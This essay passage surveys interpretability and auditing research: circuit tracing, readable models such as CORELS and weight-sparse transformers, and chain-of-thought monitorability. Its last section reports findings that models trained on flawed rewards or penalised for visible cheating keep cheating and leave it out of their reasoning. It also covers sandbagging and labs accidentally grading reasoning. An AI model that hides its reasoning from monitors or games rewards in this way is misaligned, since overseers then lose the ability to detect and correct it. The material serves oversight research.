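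So an auditor who trusted the neat description would have mispredicted the model as soon as someone relabelled the form. The study also didn't examine how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct, which is probably what an auditor would most want to know. It has no small model for comparison, because the small versions cannot do the task. It does show that a 70-billion-parameter model can have a compact set of final steps that existing tools can find.

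### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for tracing a single answer through features instead of whole heads and MLPs. The first step is to train a transcoder, which learns to imitate what the MLPs do to their input, using a few active features at a time. This differs from a sparse autoencoder, which copies a layer's activations. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to read. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features.

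The replacement imitates the original imperfectly. On a smaller 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases, in a test that left out the easiest tokens. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes" that make up the exact difference between the two models. They also freeze the attention heads, so that each word draws on earlier words exactly as it did in the original run. The replacement then gives the same output as the original, but tracing stops at each error node because nobody can trace what caused it.

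With these parts frozen, the effects of one feature on another simply add up. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 1 directly from "Dallas". Its total input is 6, and half of it came through Texas.

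A short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes that most influence the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges still remain, so a person groups related features by hand and draws a simpler diagram.

For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained both a two-step path through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, checked it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This showed that the path through Texas affected the answer.

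The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. When it worked, a trained researcher could often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understood the overall picture within one to two hours, though checks took more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

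Lindsey and colleagues say that an audit in which their method finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe, since there is a significant chance that the method missed a problem. I would expect this from a method that fails on most prompts, but it is still useful when it does find something.

The method has improved since. The 2025 graphs showed what information an attention head moved but not why it attended where it did, which for many prompts was central to the computation. Anthropic's researchers later filled in much of this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In May 2025, Anthropic released a library that lets outsiders draw such graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Other researchers have worked on automating the grouping of nodes, which people used to do by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph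 Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes one method, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes another, in which GPT-5 mini groups and labels the nodes. The second method produced useful annotations, but only for one model and fairly simple tasks.

### "Architecture, Not Scale"

Unlike the work above, *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares the same task across models of different sizes. It disputes the assumption that circuits get harder to find as models grow. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In Pythia, every attention head has its own parameters that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share some of these parameters. Developers adopted this design, called grouped-query attention, to save memory.

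He used three tasks, the first of which was the name task described above. In the second, he gave the model a random sequence in which token A was followed by B, and the model had to predict B when A appeared again. The heads that do this are called induction heads. The third task was recalling facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, he removed heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%. A low number of removed heads means that the behaviour depends on few heads.

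| Model | Attention heads | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models needed far fewer removals than the Pythia models at every size. Within Pythia, size had no consistent effect. For induction, the number of removals rose from 22 to 28 as the models grew, but the share of heads removed fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. Pythia-160M cannot do the induction task, so its figure means little. On one set of factual questions, the number of removals fell steeply with size, while on the other it moved up and down.

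These numbers don't fully support the title's claim. The two families differ in training data, tokenizer, training recipe and attention design, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without shared parameters. He also phrased the factual prompts as questions for Qwen and as unfinished sentences for Pythia. No model has more than 7 billion parameters, a tenth of Chinchilla's size.

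The removals may not be equivalent either. By his account, removing one shared part disrupts every head that uses it. Seven heads share each part in Qwen2.5-7B, so six removals could disable as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Some of the apparent concentration may just come from disabling more heads with each removal.

A more serious problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer, whose output feeds into everything that follows. A head there may be necessary for almost anything the model does. As a control, Venkatesh removed heads from other layers, which did no damage. That shows the layer-0 head is important, but not that it is specific to the task. A better control would be to remove the same head and test the model on an unrelated task.

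He also found that the same heads mattered for easy and hard facts, and he considers this stability an advantage for monitoring. But a head that matters for every task would look just as stable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) separately measures whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. It found a trade-off between these two properties in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

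This objection applies less to the smallest Qwen model, since its decisive head for names is in the last layer. Even so, the safest reading is that parameter count alone poorly predicts how many heads a behaviour depends on.

### Other comparisons across sizes

Comparing models within one family avoids the problem of mixed designs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the share of connections that ACDC kept in five Pythia models. The share fell from 30.9% in the 70-million-parameter model to 12.3% at 160 million and 2.8% at 1.4 billion, with one exception along the way. The smallest model did poorly on the task, so its figure is hard to interpret, but the other four did well.

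A circuit can take up a smaller share of a larger model and still contain more connections. If every pair of heads and MLPs counts as one possible connection, 12.3% of Pythia-160M is about 1,500 connections and 2.8% of Pythia-1.4B is about 2,300. On this rough estimate, the circuit grew by about half while the model grew almost ninefold. That leaves more to read, but the increase is far smaller than the growth shown in the table of pairs and triples.

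Finer-grained evidence suggests the opposite. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) examines how models store information for later use. It compares the damage from removing the most important features with the damage from removing random ones. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the difference stopped growing after about 20 features were removed. In models with 8 and 14 billion, it kept growing, so the larger models spread the same job over more features. Both results could be true, since a behaviour might involve a smaller share of a model's heads but use more features within them.

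### Explaining one answer and explaining a whole model

The difficulty of one explanation may therefore grow only slowly with size, if it grows at all. But explaining a whole model would take far more work, because an attribution graph covers only one token of one answer. At an hour and a half per graph, a 1,000-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work. If the success rate stayed at a quarter, most of those graphs would not give a satisfactory explanation.

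Larger models can also do more things, and each new ability needs explaining. Chinchilla, for example, has a circuit for choosing letters that its 7-billion-parameter version lacks. A model's reuse of features offsets some of this extra work. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so one explanation can cover a behaviour in several languages. Nobody knows which effect is greater in the largest models.

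AI agents could do much of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits whose workings were already known. The agents examined each component, proposed what it did, wrote code to test the idea, and tried again if the test failed. The best agents assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad roles and correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits. Their detailed descriptions of components were worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. In a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

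These circuits had two components on average, and the agents did not have to find them. The stronger agents usually started with sensible ideas but tested them with incomplete plans or faulty code. In an audit, failing at testing is worse than starting with poor ideas, because an untested explanation can be as convincing as a correct one. Newer models will probably write better tests.

Checking the agents against human experts is not straightforward either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent explained six circuits from published research, and its answers came fairly close to the experts'. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the papers. A version that read a fixed set of results, without designing any experiments, did about as well.

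Some of the disagreements came from the experts' mistakes. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mostly to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. If people can mislabel a head in a model this small, agreement with people is a weak test for agents working on models hundreds of times larger.

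Automation also makes it easier to assess whether tracing circuits is worth the effort. Agents can investigate a model purely by querying it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, reports that current tools for examining a model's internals give agents no clear advantage.

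## Models built to be readable and what they cost in performance

Instead of tracing circuits in a trained network, a developer can restrict a model's form before training so that people can follow its computation, as Caruana and colleagues did with their pneumonia model. Many researchers expect this to reduce accuracy, because the restriction rules out some functions the model could otherwise have learned, and the most accurate one may be among them.

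A restricted model cannot fit its training data better than the best unrestricted one, but how much accuracy it loses depends heavily on the data. The loss is often close to zero for tables of named facts. For language, one kind of readable model needs at least a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main claim is that neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules on tables whose columns, such as age or income, already mean something to people. She also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart's axes have no units, and its curve isn't based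 on data.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
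- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases on the Broward data. The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three-quarters of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

However, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin believes people could read it if the company published it. The example therefore shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it is weak evidence about complex models. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable additive model, the same general type as Caruana's, and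 won a prize. She reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

A particular readable model can still lose badly on a table, as logistic regression did to the neural networks in the original pneumonia project. Rudin's claim is that *some* readable model will usually do well if someone makes the effort to find it. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

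(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long even for a small dataset, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without checking them. It solved the Broward problem in under a minute.

Readable models still take skilled labour to build, since someone has to clean the data, choose meaningful columns and decide what counts as readable. That work can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results exposed problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. Yet *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that most practitioners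 never try to build a readable model, and notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. For a given dataset, let *L*(*f*) be the error of model *f* and *L*\* the lowest error any model achieves. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that comes within a small margin ε of the best:

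*R*(ε) = { *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε }

Finite data often cannot single out one best model, so the set of models with nearly the best accuracy can be large. Suppose a bank tests a model on 10,000 past loans and finds it 80% accurate. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the bank has little basis for choosing between models whose accuracy differs by less than that. Rudin argues that if the set is large and its models make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to a simple function, which would then be in the set too. She suspects that large sets are common, since methods with very different forms, such as random forests and neural networks, often score about the same on one dataset.

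The set may not include a simple model. Even an enormous set could consist entirely of complicated models that differ only in unimportant details. A developer has to search for a readable model to find out. Rudin therefore suggests that organisations introducing an opaque model might have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She also considers a stricter rule that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well.

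The argument is much weaker for images. Individual pixels, unlike columns in a table, have no meaning of their own, so a short rule about them would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains here, and her group responded by making part of the network readable. Their bird classifier picks out parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can see that the classifier matched one bird's throat to another's, but a deep network still determines what counts as similar.

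Readable models are even harder to build for open-ended language, because the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary at every step and the text has no columns to build rules from. Developers who want a readable language model have kept the large network and restricted its wiring or how it produces output.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which limits the connections between neurons. After each training step, the program zeroes all but the largest weights in each matrix. It starts by keeping every weight and gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Having so few connections per neuron discourages the network from spreading a concept over many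 neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

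The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This account of how the model does the task is complete, unlike those from the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

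By reading a second circuit, the researchers predicted a failure of the model, which shows how useful such an account can be to an auditor. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close only one bracket where a nested list needs two. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. By contrast, the description of Chinchilla's letter-choosing heads did not hold when the labels changed.

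Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team had chosen three that looked simple. On harder tasks, the models still spread concepts over several nodes that also have other functions.

Gao and colleagues found a trade-off between ability and readability. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. But making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights both shrank the circuits and improved the predictions, probably because the same number of connections could be arranged in more ways. This held only for small models, and the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

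The main obstacle is the computation a weight-sparse model needs, which is 100 to 1,000 times more than a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for this do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse model's weights are scattered, so they don't fit into these blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not close it, because routing each weight individually takes up space on the chip. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a leading model this way.

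Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study dense ones rather than replace them. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the wrong mark. A developer could build a sparse partner for one narrow behaviour, such as deception, with far less computation than it would take to cover all of the dense model's behaviour.

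A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, far more than in the dense models used for comparison. But one of those dense models had only 70 million parameters, and the result doesn't make sparse models any more efficient.

### Guide Labs' concept module

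Guide Labs, a company that sells models built to be readable, restricts how a network produces its output but leaves its internal connections unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. The paper argues that explaining a finished model is unreliable because two models with the same accuracy can yield contradictory explanations for the same input. Guide Labs takes this as a reason to set the terms of the explanation before training, whereas Rudin sees an opportunity in having so many equally good models.

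The company first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent optimization" or "Mediterranean cuisine", by having AI models tag millions of documents and merging the tags. A smaller model then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text, passage by passage. In a pilot study, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept, giving the library's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

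A concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer, which gives every possible token a score. The transformer ends with a list of numbers *h*, and the module rewrites it as

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, *u* is a similar sum for concepts the model discovered during training, and ε is the residual, meaning whatever the other two miss. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token *y* splits in the same way:

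score(*y*) = *W*ᵧ·*k* + *W*ᵧ·*u* + *W*ᵧ·ε

where *W*ᵧ is the final layer's list of weights for that token. The split is exact. If "Austin" scores 10, an auditor might find that 4 points came from a concept for state capitals, 2 from one for Texas, 3 from discovered concepts and 1 from the residual. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited the module to the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position, which keeps the list short enough to read.

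The auditor can see from this which concepts produced the score, but not why they were active. The transformer that turned "Dallas" into "Texas" is still an ordinary network, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The discovered concepts also have no names.

A label can also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would be correct, but an auditor looking for discrimination would miss the gender information. Feeding the module correct labels during training discourages this, but Guide Labs gradually stopped doing so because nobody supplies correct labels when the model is in use.

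### A scaling law for readability

The company measures four things: how well the module detects labelled concepts, how little the labelled and discovered parts overlap, how much of the output score passes through concepts of either kind, and how well each labelled concept's favoured words match its name. It trained small models over a thousandfold range of computation and fitted each measure *m* to the number of parameters *P* and training tokens *D*:

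*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*ₚ/*P*^α + *A*_D/*D*^β)

The measure approaches the constant *e* as the numbers of parameters and tokens grow, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly each term shrinks. For the match between concepts and names in Steerling's model family, α is 0.022 and β is 0.346. Doubling the parameters therefore shrinks the first term by about 1.5%, while doubling the tokens shrinks the second by about 21%.

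Detection and separation, by contrast, improve mainly with model size. With the same computing budget, a larger model trained on less text did better on both. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this as evidence against the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

The predictions for Steerling-8B are a harder test because it is much larger than the models used to fit the curves. The table compares these predictions with those of a simpler law that uses only total computation.

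| Measure | Better when | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and discovered parts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of score from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match with names (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs says that separation turned out better than predicted, but this is true only of the simpler law. The law with separate terms for size and data fitted the small models more closely, but it predicted an overlap of 0.62, and the actual figure was 1.55, two and a half times as high. The overlap had risen sharply in the last third of the main training run, which had not happened in the company's smaller trial runs, and it reached 1.55 only after Guide Labs changed the training penalty. These results are a weak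 basis for predicting how well much larger models would separate their concepts.

The detection figure is less impressive than it looks because it averages over all the labelled concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage had ten labels, a detector that ignored the text and guessed each concept's average frequency would score 0.003 or better.

All four measures also apply to Guide Labs' own module, which ordinary models don't have. They support the claim that this kind of module works better in a larger model, but they can't show whether the transformer beneath it, or a larger model from another developer, is easier to understand.

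### The price of the module

Madsen and colleagues describe the loss in performance as small and constant across model sizes. The module's share of parameters falls from 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% at 8 billion, but the evidence on accuracy is less clear. Models with the module improved faster with added computation than those without it, which the researchers attribute partly to the module overloading the smallest models. Extrapolating those trends to larger models could therefore understate the loss.

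Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. According to Madsen and colleagues, those models used 2 to 16 times more computation. Five of the six were also compared with Steerling after tuning, on a partly different set of tests. Steerling trailed these five by an average of about 6 points before tuning and about 12 points after.

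Readability explains only part of that gap. Guide Labs trained Steerling on little mathematics and code. Late in the main run, it also hid too much of the text from the model, which lowered some scores until further training restored them. A fair test would require an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. The residual is the clearest sign that readability itself lowers performance. Removing it would have made the model's predictions depend entirely on concepts, but performance dropped so much in a trial that the researchers kept it.

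### Choosing between a readable and an opaque model

A bank that scores applicants using tabular data should start with a readable model. The bank may lose no accuracy by doing so, and the main cost is skilled labour. It should switch to an opaque model only if the gain in accuracy justifies losing the ability to check every rule.

Developers of general-purpose language models have no equally good option. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the computation, so a sparse version of a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and each answer would cost more by a similar factor. These costs rule out selling such models, though small ones remain useful for research. The concept module is cheap enough to sell and suits customers who want to know which topics influenced an answer, but it would not give a rejected mortgage applicant the full reason for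 the decision.

The bank could also use a language model to read payslips and bank statements and fill in a table, which staff can check against the documents. The bank could then apply a short list of rules to the table to make the decision.

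## How training pressure changes the reasoning a model writes down

Most leading language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, although developers do not build these models to be readable. An auditor can read this text, called the chain of thought, without access to the model's parameters or activations. If a bank's model writes "the second job ended in March, so that income does not count", a loan officer can check the claim against the payslips.

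The comparison is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what the model computed. Training usually rewards the answer regardless of whether the reasoning describes that computation accurately, so a developer's choice of rewards can make the reasoning more or less informative in a model of any size.

### Why written reasoning can be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in a chain of thought. One is that a model has to use the text as working memory when a task requires a long enough series of dependent steps. A transformer's layers run in order, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token, which the model reads when it produces the next one.

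Models often write down reasoning out of habit rather than need, including phrases such as "Let's hack" before they exploit a flaw in a test. Habit is a weaker basis for auditing than need because further training can remove the habit. Even when a model needs to write down its reasoning to complete a task, only some of that reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text, and a harmful action that takes little reasoning may leave no trace.

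Reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, has helped auditors so far. Developers usually score only the final answer, so a model isn't penalised for writing down incriminating reasoning, whereas its replies to users have to look helpful and harmless. But it isn't rewarded for describing its reasoning accurately either.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer at once and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with producing more tokens, although the words do not describe that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

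No single test detects all three. To look for after-the-fact justifications, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the hint changed the answer. They also edit the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it, and paraphrase it to see whether performance drops.

An auditor can often manage with less than complete faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its account is incomplete, but anyone who knows the times tables can follow it. They therefore measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The observer, or monitor, is usually another AI model. In its simplest form the score is

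g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor passes)

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating programs and passes 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all programs at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI's study "Monitoring Monitorability", which the company announced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), used 13 evaluations of three types:

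- Intervention tests change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the result.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

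Intervention tests need a correction because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time with the hint and 10% without. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of those 50 points, or 80%, so a monitor that flags 80% of these answers gets the maximum detection score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the real target is counterfactual, since a hint caused an answer only if the answer would not have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the hint, so the score cannot show whether the monitor flagged the answers that the hint caused.

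OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor given the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and outputs. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy, where monitorability was very low. Asking the model afterwards whether it had done "something sketchy" improved the scores, but less when the monitor received only the reply without the reasoning behind it.

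OpenAI has released most of the test data, so other developers can now run the same tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the Beam model matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests.

### Rewarding only the outcome

OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence about larger ones, and OpenAI has since reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

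One test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), seemed to show a decline late in training. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to a statistical artefact. They had sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every problem where sandbagging looked more common with it. When an intervention has no effect, chance alone produces such a difference in about half the problems. As the model stopped sandbagging, these chance cases came to make up most of the score, and the monitor naturally found no sign of sandbagging in them.

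The researchers now use some of the samples to select problems and the rest to score them. Under this rule, too few problems remain after about step 600 to report a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability held up.

Outcome rewards can do more damage when they are wrong. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. In the first task, the instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally good, and the flawed reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the flawed reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

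Models trained with the flawed rewards did the wrong thing in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the correctly trained ones. A monitor that read the task and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the wrong cases. In the word-limit task, the models still wrote about staying within the limit in their reasoning, but their answers were up to three times the limit. Using a stronger monitor raised the scores by only about 0.1, and it caught no more cases in the Gemini task because the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning who had written the responses.

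The monitor did not see the outputs, and anyone who did could have caught the long answers by counting words. The Gemini task is closer to an auditor's problem because a single preference for one response looks like ordinary judgement. A mortgage model rewarded for agreeing with biased past decisions could likewise learn the bias while writing only about income and debts. However, Yan and Hewitt's rewards contradicted the task throughout training, which is much more extreme than an occasional faulty reward in a large run.

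The researchers also tested a partial remedy. An AI model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and describes what the reward seems to favour. The developer then repeats the training, adding this description to half of the prompts when generating practice answers, which teaches the model to mention the reward in its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The models still did the wrong thing in 79% of cases, so the method helps detect a faulty reward but does not correct it. In the Gemini task, it also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models.

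### Shorter reasoning and larger models

OpenAI found that models with longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor. But long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to reward brevity. A model trained to be brief may leave out steps that an auditor needs.

The evidence is mixed on whether training models to reason more briefly makes their reasoning harder to monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites one earlier study in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect, although some models avoided the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Another study found that length penalties did reduce monitorability, but only in toy tasks. The 2026 paper compares three ways of shortening reasoning in three models and finds that harm is avoidable.

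In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to answer science questions more briefly. Its median reasoning length fell from 681 tokens to 230. Another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The share of correct answers also fell, from 50% to 44%.

In theory, increasing a model's size has a similar effect to brevity, because a larger network does more computation for each token and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computation used in initial training a hundredfold, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. It then ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared their monitorability at equal capability.

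In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. Unlike the studies of neurons and circuits, this result suggests that larger models are harder to audit. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

A developer could therefore choose the smaller model to make oversight easier and accept what OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose the large model needs 10 units of computation per token and writes 500 tokens, or 5,000 units in total. A model a fifth of the size needs about 2 units per token, but if it has to write 4,000 tokens to do equally well, the total is 8,000. Each answer then takes 60% more computation, and the user probably waits longer. The developer could instead use the extra 3,000 units for longer reasoning from the large model, which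 would add slightly more capability but less monitorability than switching to the smaller one.

This option works only if the large model is running on low effort, because a small model may be unable to match a large one that already reasons at length.

### Penalising objectionable thoughts

When a monitor finds a model writing about how to cheat, developers can penalise that reasoning in training. The model can then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, and training rewards both equally. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that models trained this way can keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

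OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought for this reason. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had graded them by mistake while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

An outside reviewer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure had raised about deploying these models. The remaining worry is about rare but important thoughts. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks during training. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, the grader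 would have penalised about 15 in a million of all attempts (the review mistakenly gives ten times that). Training is on such a large scale that even this might teach a model to leave such thoughts out without changing its general monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed signs of such thoughts at perhaps 3%.

Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale when it exposed the chain of thought to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Anthropic's safety case at the time relied little on written reasoning.

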